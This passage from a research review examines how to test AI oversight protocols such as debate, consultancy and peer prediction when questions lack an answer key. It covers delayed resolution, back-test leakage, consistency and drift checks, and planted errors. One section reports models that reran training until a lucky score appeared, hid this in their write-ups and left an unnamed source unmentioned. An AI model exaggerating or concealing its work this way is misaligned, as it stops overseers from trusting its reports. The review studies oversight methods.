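| Ackerman and colleagues' experts, average | 0.77 | −0.028 | +0.012 |
| Ackerman and colleagues' experts, median | 0.90 | −0.080 | −0.040 |
| The White House, treated as certain of a leak | 0 | +0.280 | +0.320 |

For the move from 60% to 80%, the choice of survey makes little difference. The debate would count as harmful only to someone who puts the probability of a natural origin below the midpoint of 70%, and every survey estimate is above that. The objection is much more serious for the move from 70% to 90%. The average and the median come from the same 168 people, but the debate harmed the judge according to the average and helped according to the median.

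Experimenters can deal with this by reporting the midpoint, so that readers can apply their own q. They can also count how many experts' probabilities lie on each side of it. In Ackerman and colleagues' survey, 93 of the 168 experts (55%) put the probability of a natural origin above 80%, so a slim majority would regard the move from 70% to 90% as an improvement. With a true-or-false key, the experimenter would have had to say that the debate either clearly helped or clearly harmed.

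Probabilistic labels also make the measured effect less sensitive to small disagreements. When a judge moves by 20 points, changing q by 0.1 alters the measured effect by 0.04, while switching a label from "false" to "true" alters it by 0.4. The experts' probabilities may still be inaccurate. To test them, researchers need to check how often claims that experts rate at 77% turn out to be true, which they can do only on questions that later evidence has settled.

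A more basic difficulty for oversight research is that a q taken from experts describes what they know now. The virus had only one origin, so the claim is already true or false. Suppose an AI debater found decisive evidence of natural spillover and moved the judge from 77% to 99%. Against a label of 77%, the judge's expected loss would rise by about 0.05, even though the judge had moved closer to the truth. The label would penalise a protocol for teaching the judge something the experts did not know.

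## Scoring judgements after the scientific question is resolved

In delayed-resolution evaluation, judges answer a question while it is open, and experimenters wait for new evidence from a trial, replication or updated review before writing the answer key and scoring the answers. This way, a judge who learned something the experts did not know gets credit for it.

### Setting up the test

An experiment that includes a question about hospital masks might run as follows.

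1. **Choose open questions.** The experimenters look for studies already under way, so that a result is likely to arrive. One is a registered trial comparing N95 respirators with medical masks.
2. **Fix the resolution rule and date.** "Respirators work better" is too vague to score. A usable claim is that the trial's first published report will show at least 20% fewer confirmed COVID-19 infections in the respirator group. The experimenters will drop the question if no report appears by the end of 2028.
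3. **Record answers with and without the protocol.** Each judge gives a verdict and a probability before the debate and again afterwards. A comparison group spends the same time reading about the question without a debate.
4. **Store everything.** Someone outside the team keeps a dated copy of the answers, transcripts, model versions and plan of analysis.
5. **Score the answers.** When the trial reports, a person who has not seen the verdicts applies the rule.

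The scoring rule has to be set before the result is known because there are many reasonable ways to read a study. Researchers who applied 13 definitions of a successful replication to a large set of social-science studies got success rates from 29% to 75%. An experimenter who chose the definition afterwards could choose one that favoured debate.

Without an answer key, experimenters cannot tell at the start which debater is honest, or sort the debaters' sources by answer as Rahman and colleagues did. For consultancy, they would run two sessions on each question, one for each answer, and learn later which consultant had been right. They could then calculate the measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), which compares how strongly a judge believes a truthful AI system and a lying one. If the judge believes the truthful one with probability 0.8 and the liar with probability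 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The benchmark's software runs on questions that already have labels, but the formula also works with labels added after the judge answers.

### Forecasting whether findings replicate

The closest working examples come from research on forecasting. In April 2023, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran prediction markets on 30 published social science findings (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). Other researchers were testing whether each finding would replicate, or appear again in new data, and had not yet published the results. Traders bought and sold contracts on the outcome for 12 hours, and the closing price served as the probability of replication.

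For 15 of the findings, separate markets were run with academic researchers alone, software agents alone, and the two together. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replications. The average gap between the closing price and the outcome was 0.44 for researchers alone, 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.48 for agents alone. The corresponding Brier scores were 0.244, 0.258 and 0.262 respectively, while pricing every finding at 50% would score 0.25. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat the agents, as Chakravorti and colleagues emphasise, but the agents were easy to beat. They priced all 30 findings between 0.61 and 0.76, in effect predicting that every finding would replicate, and 17 did.

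This experiment comes closest to testing a protocol, because it compared people's judgements with and without AI. But the agents offered no arguments and had no more knowledge than the researchers, so the experiment did not test whether people can supervise a more capable system.

Forecasting replications is also hard for AI systems on their own. The Center for Open Science held a three-round contest for automated methods, and its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* summarises all three rounds.

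| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the highest-rated fifth of claims minus that of the lowest-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

These results slightly overstate the teams' performance, because the organisers counted each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known. The third round's claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and teams may have expected too many successes after seeing the earlier results. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a consistent score below 0.20 as the threshold for automated forecasts to be useful in evaluating research.

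### Forecasting unpublished results and live events

AI models do better at predicting the size of an effect in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the public plans of studies, nearly all randomised trials. The studies' results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. For 862 results from 21 papers, half of the forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

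Resolution rules need to allow for questions that the published papers don't answer, as Vivalt's study shows. AI models wrote 14,103 questions from the study plans, but only 1,459 (10%) were used in the main analysis. Many asked about results that the papers never reported, or reported for a different group or period. Reviewers matched questions to results without seeing the forecasts, so they could not favour matches that made the models look good.

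ForecastBench, run continuously by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on questions about events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others concern regularly published data such as share prices. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison depends on extrapolating from human forecasts last collected in 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus, is more cautious because a team of professionals outscored a team of the best AI systems in all four of the platform's quarterly contests.

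*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out a simpler comparison, between forecasters' scores and the score they would get by copying the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on its market questions. Of 527 forecasters, including AI systems and the superforecasters' median, 442 scored worse than that price, and none beat it convincingly after allowing for the number of comparisons. An oversight experiment needs the same check. If judges see a poll of experts before a debate, their judgements after the debate should score better than copying the poll.

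None of these projects tested debate, consultancy or another oversight protocol. The Metaculus review cites the nearest result from forecasting, a study in which 991 people forecast 24% to 28% more accurately with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo. That study did not measure whether people can detect wrong advice from an AI.

### When practitioners agree with each other but not with the results

Outcome data can reveal errors that a consensus label would hide. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) studied A/B tests, which are randomised experiments in which a company shows visitors two versions of a web page and records which one leads to more sales or sign-ups. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience looked at both versions in 50 past tests and picked the one they thought had won. All 50 tests had statistically significant results, and each version had won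 half the time.

The 15 practitioners were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and their most confident answers were right 49.3% of the time. They still agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Dooskin estimates that together they supplied about as much independent evidence as 1.8 people would have.

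If an experimenter had used the majority vote as the consensus label, 26 of the 50 labels would have been wrong. A debate that taught judges to think like practitioners would have raised measured accuracy to almost 100% while leaving true accuracy at about 50%. The same can happen with AI systems trained on expert opinion. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three systems that learned to predict experts' views on which claims would replicate. Their forecasts matched the range of the experts' judgements reasonably well but did not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not.

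Dooskin's paper comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI evaluations of web pages, and a low score for human experts suits its business. But the paper also reports that the company's own AI judge did little better than chance. Fifty tests are too few to rule out modest skill, and web design may be less predictable than medicine, where experts have theories and earlier trials to draw on.

The study also shows that a recorded outcome can be unreliable. In the larger collection of tests it drew on, 148 of 336 recorded winners (44%) came from tests without a statistically significant difference, where someone had just recorded whichever version was ahead. A resolution rule should state how clear a result has to be before it counts.

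### How many judgements an experiment needs

Suppose experimenters want to detect a rise in accuracy from 63% to 70%, about the size of the gain in the COVID-19 debates. If one group of judges works alone and another uses the protocol, an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level requires, in each group,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.63 × 0.37 + 0.70 × 0.30] / 0.07² ≈ 710 independent judgements

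Judgements on questions that never resolve cannot be scored, so if a third of the questions resolve in time, each of the two groups needs about 2,130 judgements, or 4,260 in total.

A paired design needs fewer because it compares each judge's answer after the debate with the same judge's answer before it. Judges who answer the same way both times cancel out, so the noise comes only from those who switch. If a share D of the judges switch, the number of debates required is approximately

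n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / 0.07²

Mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment switched in about 24% of debates, which gives roughly 380 debates. The table shows how both designs depend on the share of questions that produce a usable result.

| Usable share of questions | Separate groups, judgements in each | Paired design, debates |
|---|---|---|
| 89%, as in the third replication contest (41 of 46) | 800 | 430 |
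| One third | 2,130 | 1,150 |
| 10%, as in Vivalt's study | 6,900 | 3,700 |

With pairing, judges might improve simply by thinking about a question for longer. The comparison group that reads without a debate measures this effect, but it makes the study more expensive. Alternatively, different judges can answer the same questions under two protocols, so that an unusually hard question lowers both scores.

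The formulas also assume independent judgements. If ten judges hear debates about the same drug and all become more confident in it, one disappointing trial will lower all ten scores. With ten judges per question and a correlation of 0.1 between their gains, the number of debates needed rises from 380 to about 730, spread over 73 resolved questions. Recruiting more judges is much easier than finding more trials, so the number of resolved questions will probably limit the sample size.

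### What the resolved questions leave out

Questions that resolve within a few years are mostly about one measurable outcome, such as infections in a trial. They are seldom about the best explanation of a disease or the long-term effects of a policy, where a reliable overseer might be most valuable. A protocol that does well on questions that resolve quickly may do less well on these harder-to-settle ones, and researchers will have no later result to show them the difference.

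Questions that resolve early can also be a biased sample. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036, which can only resolve early as "yes" because "no" has to wait until 2036. Similarly, researchers may stop a drug trial early because the benefit is already clear, so an experimenter who scores whatever has resolved after two years could have too many effective drugs in the answer key. A protocol that made judges more optimistic would then look better than it is. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the scoring date.

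Rankings can also depend on which questions resolve first. ForecastBench adds new systems to its preliminary ranking, which is based on the data questions, about ten days after they submit forecasts. In July 2026, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on that ranking, but only two were ahead on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about unusual events.

The study that resolves a question can be wrong too. Suppose half of a set of treatments work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit from one that doesn't. About 11% of the labels will then be wrong. Nobody can know beforehand which trials will be wrong by chance, so these errors should be unrelated to the judges' verdicts. They reduce a true gain of seven points to a measured 5.4 and raise the number of judgements needed in each group from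 710 to about 1,240. Vivalt corrects for this noise by subtracting the error expected from chance in the studies, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.015 where the papers gave enough information.

If judgements are scored against a later consensus, that consensus may share the judges' errors. An updated guideline may rest on the same flawed studies that persuaded the judges, and a committee may be slow to change its position, as WHO was on the airborne spread of COVID-19. A new trial is therefore a better basis for scoring than a new statement, and an updated review is most useful when it includes substantial new evidence.

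By the time a two-year trial produces results, the AI models in the experiment will be out of date. A result about a protocol is more useful than a result about a particular debater, but protocols may stop working as debaters become more persuasive. Experimenters could add new questions every few months and run the current models on all the questions still open. This would produce a steady supply of results and show whether the protocol's benefit grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

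A more basic difficulty is that nobody, including the debaters, knows the answer during the debate. In the reading experiments, the honest debater had seen the story, but in a debate about an unfinished trial, both debaters are guessing, though they may know the literature better than the judge does. If the outcome is largely unpredictable, as it seems to have been in the A/B tests, even an excellent protocol will show almost no gain. Experimenters should therefore include only the kinds of questions on which informed forecasters have beaten chance in the past. They could also ask researchers with a finished but unpublished study to show the debaters the data, which would give the debaters real knowledge to convey and shorten the wait.

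### Back-tests

A back-test avoids the wait by using questions that have already been settled. The experimenters might take a drug trial published in 2019, give the debaters and judge only what was known in 2018, and score the verdicts immediately. Later knowledge is difficult to keep out, because a model may have seen the outcome, or evidence of it, in training. Researchers call this leakage.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not fully remove hindsight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before all the models' training data ended and others resolved afterwards. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. Asking models to write out their reasoning did not close it either, even though over 98% of the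 written reasoning contained no reference to later events. A debate test could therefore be contaminated by hindsight even if an experimenter found no sign of it in the transcripts. Models also recall historical medical guidance poorly, which adds to the problem.

Some of that 52% may be legitimate. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training cut-offs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Their training data contains more information about the months just before the cut-off, which helps them predict what happens soon afterwards. Comparing scores before and after a cut-off therefore cannot separate leakage from up-to-date background knowledge.

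To measure leakage directly, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Even weak recall of an outcome matters because the Brier score squares the error. If it moves a forecast halfway to the truth, the Brier loss falls by three quarters.

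With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest. This is a problem for back-tests on contested science, because the most informative cases are those with surprising results. Comparing judges with and without debate would not necessarily remove the problem. An AI judge may retain partial information about a trial's result, and a debater's mention of the trial may make that information easier to retrieve. The experimenters would then record this as a benefit of debate.

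Zhang and Stadie also tested commercial models for leakage by checking whether performance changed suddenly at the cut-off date. They found such a change in GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in five other models, although their test could have missed smaller effects.

Searching for old documents can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", limiting the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only after the pandemic began. Such results would give debaters in a back-test on the origin of COVID-19 a hint that no one had in 2018. Website owners also update pages without changing the date. A fixed collection of dated documents is safer than a live search engine.

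### Tests that newer models have already read

Even a withheld answer may stay secret for only one generation of models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method that teaches a model from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips but had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none.

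Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they disclosed little or none of this in their write-ups. A judge who saw only the write-ups would have had good reason to believe them. The withheld method gave the researchers a standard for comparison, but they found the exaggeration by checking the models' work.

While Epoch AI was preparing the results, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, but it had searched the code for that name while working. Its score therefore partly measured memory rather than the ability to invent a method. An experimenter who reused the task to compare oversight protocols would have to keep using the older models or find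 a new unpublished method.

Researchers can rule out most leakage by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model trained on text up to that year and mentions families of models with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with four billion parameters. Chat training must use the same cut-off, because example answers written later could contain later knowledge. *DatedGPT* (2026) therefore applies yearly cut-offs to a model's general training and takes dates into account when teaching it to follow instructions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its dated models as a conservative lower bound, meaning that a more capable model without leakage could probably do better.

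Models of this size are too weak to stand in for the most advanced debaters, but one might serve as a judge, since the judge in an oversight experiment is supposed to know less. The yearly cut-offs cover the same period as the Cochrane reviews in MedChangeQA. A model with a 2010 cut-off could therefore judge a medical claim that reviewers reversed in 2015 without having memorised the answer. Modern debaters who know about the reversal would argue from papers published by 2010. The experimenters would first need to check that such a small model can follow a debate, and would have to stop the debaters from bringing in later findings.

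## Testing oversight without an answer key

Some questions will not be settled soon enough to be useful, and experts' probabilities for them may be little better than guesses. Experimenters who cannot defend any label can still check a judge's verdicts for contradictions, or plant a flaw in an argument and see whether the judge finds it. These tests do not measure accuracy, but they can show that a protocol is failing. The table also includes one method that needs labels, because it measures whether a protocol rewards honesty.

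| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting disagreements | Several experts' answers to the same questions | The fewest errors they can have made | Whether they are right when they agree |
| Consistency checks | A judge's answers to logically related questions | The number or size of the contradictions | Which answer is wrong |
| Belief-drift scores | A judge's probabilities before and after a debate | Whether the first probability predicts the change | Whether the judge moved toward the truth |
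| Debates on matters of opinion | Subjective questions and the debaters' own views | Which side persuades the judge | Which side is right |
| Planted errors | Arguments with and without a known flaw | Flaws caught and false alarms | Whether judges catch flaws of unknown kinds |
| Truth-telling scores | A labeled question, argued from each side | How much better truth-telling does than lying | Whether the same holds without labels |
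| Peer prediction | Several models' answers | How well each answer helps predict the others | Whether all the models share an error |

### What disagreement proves

If ten experts split six to four on a true-or-false claim, either four or six of them are wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning into a method for detecting unreliable graders.

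In one example, two experts each sort ten items into two categories, such as "true" and "false". The first expert marks four items true and the second marks seven. We can tell from these counts alone that they disagree on at least three items. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so together they have made at least three errors and cannot both have scored 90%. If an experimenter required 90% from each expert, at least one has failed, though we can't tell which from the counts. Both experts may also be wrong on items where they agree.

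Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should report how accurate those experts could be. In MT-Bench, a dataset of judgements about which of two chatbot responses is better, human experts agree about 80% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer, their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. It could be far lower, or the comparisons may have no right answer.

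### Contradictions within one judge's answers

A judge who accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this to find errors that two AI models share. Suppose both models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, and in 10 pairs both accept the false claim. In six of those pairs they also accept the true one, so the contradiction proves a shared error without any labels. In the other four they reject the true claim, which makes their answers consistent but wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone can't distinguish those four pairs from pairs the models judged correctly.

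On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of it false. Pairing models from different developers barely reduced the number of shared errors.

A debate experiment could use the same check by giving a judge a claim in one session and its opposite in another. Cloth masks cannot be both much worse than medical masks and equally effective, so a judge who accepted both claims would be wrong about at least one, whatever the evidence showed. Rejecting both claims would not always be an error, because some of the opposing claims in *Check-COVID* can both be false.

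*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) checks probabilities against ten rules. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a claim cannot be more probable than something it implies. The paper scores each violation by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities.

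Suppose a judge gives 70% to the claim that respirators prevent more infections than medical masks and, when asked separately, 50% to the claim that they don't. Changing these to 60% and 40% removes the contradiction. It also lowers the judge's combined Brier loss on the two claims, from 0.34 to 0.32 if respirators are better and from 0.74 to 0.72 if they are not. The improvement of 0.02 is certain, but it is much smaller than the 0.40 difference in loss that depends on whether respirators are better.

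Paleka and colleagues tested AI forecasters on questions that had resolved after the models' training. Overall inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Part of this correlation reflects general ability, because more capable models do better at both. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy some of the consistency rules, the forecasts became more consistent but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks. The evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions with known outcomes, so an experimenter who applies the checks to open questions assumes that the relationship still holds.

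### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

A rational judge who is 60% confident cannot expect to be 75% confident, on average, after a debate. A judge with reason to expect that should already be 75% confident. New evidence may change the judge's confidence a lot, but the judge should not be able to predict the direction.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this rule into a measurement. Across many questions, they fit a straight line to the judge's starting beliefs and the later changes:

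change in belief = β₀ + M × starting belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score, named after martingales, which are processes without predictable drift. If M is 0.1 and two beliefs start 50 points apart, the gap grows by 5 points on average. A positive score therefore suggests that the judge is becoming entrenched, while a negative one suggests overreaction.

One study tested six AI models on forecasting questions, opinions posted to a Reddit forum for people willing to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model estimated each belief from the written reasoning. When models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasts, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions.

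The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves. None of the 18 debate scores on forecasting questions differed clearly from zero, but 11 of the 18 on paper reviews were clearly positive. Debate may therefore entrench beliefs in one subject but not another, although the debate scores were less precise than the other scores.

On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. He and colleagues did not find this relationship for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of a paper's quality. As with the consistency checks, the evidence that the score reflects accuracy came from questions with known outcomes. There was no such evidence for paper reviews, the subject most like a scientific dispute.

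A judge who never changes a belief scores zero, and so does one whose confidence rises by 15 points on every question, because M measures only the slope. The rule requires both the slope and the intercept, β₀, to be zero, so experimenters should report β₀ as well. Judges can also break the rule while becoming better calibrated. If a debate makes overconfident judges more cautious, their high probabilities fall and their low ones rise, which gives a negative score.

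Measurement error can also produce a negative score. Suppose a judge's belief stays at 60%, but the experimenter first records it as 65% and then correctly as 60%. The record shows a fall from a high starting value. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes this problem in tests of AI agents and reduces it by using an earlier, separate measurement of the belief in the calculation.

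### Debates on matters of opinion

Before their experiment on supersonic aircraft and other technical subjects, Carro's team ran debates on questions for which they could not write an answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The team asked four AI models for their views on 300 questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the team reworded the question. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

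Without an answer key, the researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy. They used each debater's own view in place of a label and counted a model as subjectively dishonest if it argued against its own view. They reported how often each side won and had GPT-5 compare the quality of individual arguments.

All four models were more persuasive when defending their own views, but GPT-5 rated the arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant. An experimenter who used persuasiveness as a substitute for accuracy could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who used GPT-5's ratings.

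Carro and colleagues interpret the first result as support for the idea behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result may have a simpler explanation. AI models often share moral opinions, so a debater defending its own view may also have been defending the judge's. Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, regardless of which models were arguing. The researchers themselves conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

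When debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance in five of six pairings. If speaking order alone decides who wins, the protocol has a fault that experimenters can detect without knowing the right answer. But here the first speaker had also chosen which side to defend, after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and models often switched to the described judge's side. The real judge, Haiku, was not instructed to hold the described views, so the second speaker may have won partly because it was left with the side Haiku preferred. Assigning sides at random would separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of side.

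### Planting a known error

Experimenters can know that an argument is bad without knowing whether its conclusion is true. The Danish mask trial, for example, left open whether masks protect the wearer. An experimenter could rewrite the paper's discussion section to claim that the trial proved masks useless, then test whether a debate helps judges find the mistake. The experimenter can defend labeling that reasoning as flawed even though the effect of masks is still unsettled.

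The experiment also needs unaltered arguments to measure false alarms, because a judge who rejects everything would catch every planted error. If debate raised detection from 50% to 70% but also raised false alarms from 10% to 30%, judges might only have become more suspicious.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers material of this kind for oversight research, with correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems and expert confirmation of each error. Because expert confirmation is expensive, *FLAWS* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which AI models insert errors into machine learning papers. This method cannot guarantee that every inserted error is valid, so a judge who correctly finds no error in a harmless change would lose marks. Models also had more trouble identifying errors inserted by GPT-5 than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a detection rate depends on which model inserted the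 errors.

When experimenters plant errors in published papers, the ground truth is their judgment, or a reviewer's, that the altered passage is wrong and the original is sound. But published papers contain mistakes of their own, and a judge who finds one may be recorded as raising a false alarm. Experimenters can also plant only the kinds of error they know about, and a field that is wrong as a whole may have missed a different kind.

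### Does the protocol reward truth-telling?

Judge accuracy can be misleading even with a perfect answer key. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. The judge would therefore be over 90% accurate on that sample while providing no oversight, since it would believe a dishonest system just as often.

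Their own score measures the gap in the judge's belief between a truthful run and a lying one, and it would be zero for this judge. They calculated their results with the Brier score instead of logarithms, which makes the score twice the difference between the two probabilities.

The demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Halving the published scores gives the average gap between the judge's belief in the true answer and its belief in the false one.

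| Protocol | Advantage of the true answer |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 62 points |
| One argument from one side | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 14 to 18 points |

The judge did best with debate, but only 6 to 9 points better than with no help. The judge did much worse after questioning a consultant than after reading a single argument, perhaps because the consultant could tailor its replies to the judge's doubts.

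This test requires known answers, because someone must decide which of the two runs was honest. A wrong label reverses the sign of that question's score, so with 10% of labels wrong at random, a 70-point advantage would appear as 56 points. On an open question, an experimenter could still measure how much more persuasive one answer is than the other, but not whether the protocol favours the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that protocols that do well on their benchmark may do so only where ground truth is available.

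### Peer prediction

In peer prediction, an answer earns a reward if it helps someone predict what others will answer. The idea comes from economics, where researchers use it to encourage honest reports that they cannot check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to AI models.

Suppose a small AI model, called the expert, gives model B's answer a 40% chance. After reading model A's answer, it raises that to 80%. Model A then receives a score of log(0.8) − log(0.4), or about 0.69. The process repeats for every pair of models. An informative answer should help the expert more than an evasive or misleading one. If the participants share the same background expectations and certain other conditions hold, no model can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest.

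Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, then retrained it using these rewards and recovered most of the lost truthfulness. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped train. Asking a small model to rate the answers worked less well. But in one test with four participants, the method rewarded deception when at least half of them were deceptive. Using a smaller expert gave better results in that test.

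Models can share an error without being dishonest. Suppose nearly every model has learned that a drug works from the same flawed early trial. The expert initially estimates a 50% chance that another model will answer "it works". Reading that answer from one model raises the estimate to 90%, while reading "it doesn't work" lowers it to 30%. If the next model repeats the error, the first answer scores about 0.59 and the correct one about -0.51. The theory guarantees that the scoring rewards honesty under its assumptions, but a model can honestly report a false belief. A dissenter might recover some of the lost score by explaining why the other models will get it wrong.

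AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

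Answer keys sometimes contain errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from two companies all missed the same six of 46 GPQA questions, and lists flawed questions among the possible reasons. Without an independent check, an experimenter cannot tell whether the models share a misconception or the label is wrong.

### From settled questions to open ones

Most oversight experiments use settled questions to learn how a protocol will work on open ones. The reason to expect the results to carry over is that judging an argument takes skills that do not depend on whether anyone knows the answer. On either kind of question, a debater can expose a misquoted paper, an arithmetic error or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Few people would trust debate on open questions if it failed on settled ones.

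Experimenters choose settled questions because the evidence strongly favours one answer, but this also gives the honest debater an advantage. On an open question, both debaters may have respectable evidence, neither may know who is right, and the best verdict may be "uncertain". A protocol that makes judges very confident in the better-supported answer will do well on settled questions, but that confidence is a fault when the evidence is balanced.

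Methods can become much less effective when researchers apply them to new questions, even if the answers to both the old and new questions are settled. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on data like its training data and 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets, so it kept only about half of its advantage over chance.

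Peer prediction varied even more. Its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Someone who tested the method on biology and then used it for general knowledge would have tended to reward the less accurate models. Open scientific questions may be closer to biology than to general knowledge, but success in one subject doesn't show that the method will work in another.

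Results on settled claims are therefore better evidence that a specific skill will carry over to open claims than that an accuracy gain will stay the same size. If debate helps judges notice unsupported conclusions in settled medicine, it will probably help them notice some in disputed medicine too. But a seven-point gain in accuracy on settled claims gives little reason to expect a seven-point gain on open ones.

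Experimenters can test how far the gain carries over to unsettled questions by grouping settled ones according to how divided specialists were before the decisive evidence arrived. Suppose debate, using only the earlier evidence, improves accuracy by 12 points where specialists agreed, 7 where a minority dissented and 2 where they were evenly split. The overall average would be a poor prediction for questions that still divide specialists. If the gain stayed near 7 points in every group, the case for expecting a similar gain on those questions would be much stronger.

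Researchers can also run the tests that need no answer key on both settled and open questions. If judges contradict themselves after 5% of debates on settled claims and 20% of debates on open ones, the protocol is working differently on the two groups, and researchers should not assume that the accuracy measured on settled claims applies to open ones. Similar rates would be encouraging, but judges can be equally consistent on open questions and still be wrong more often.
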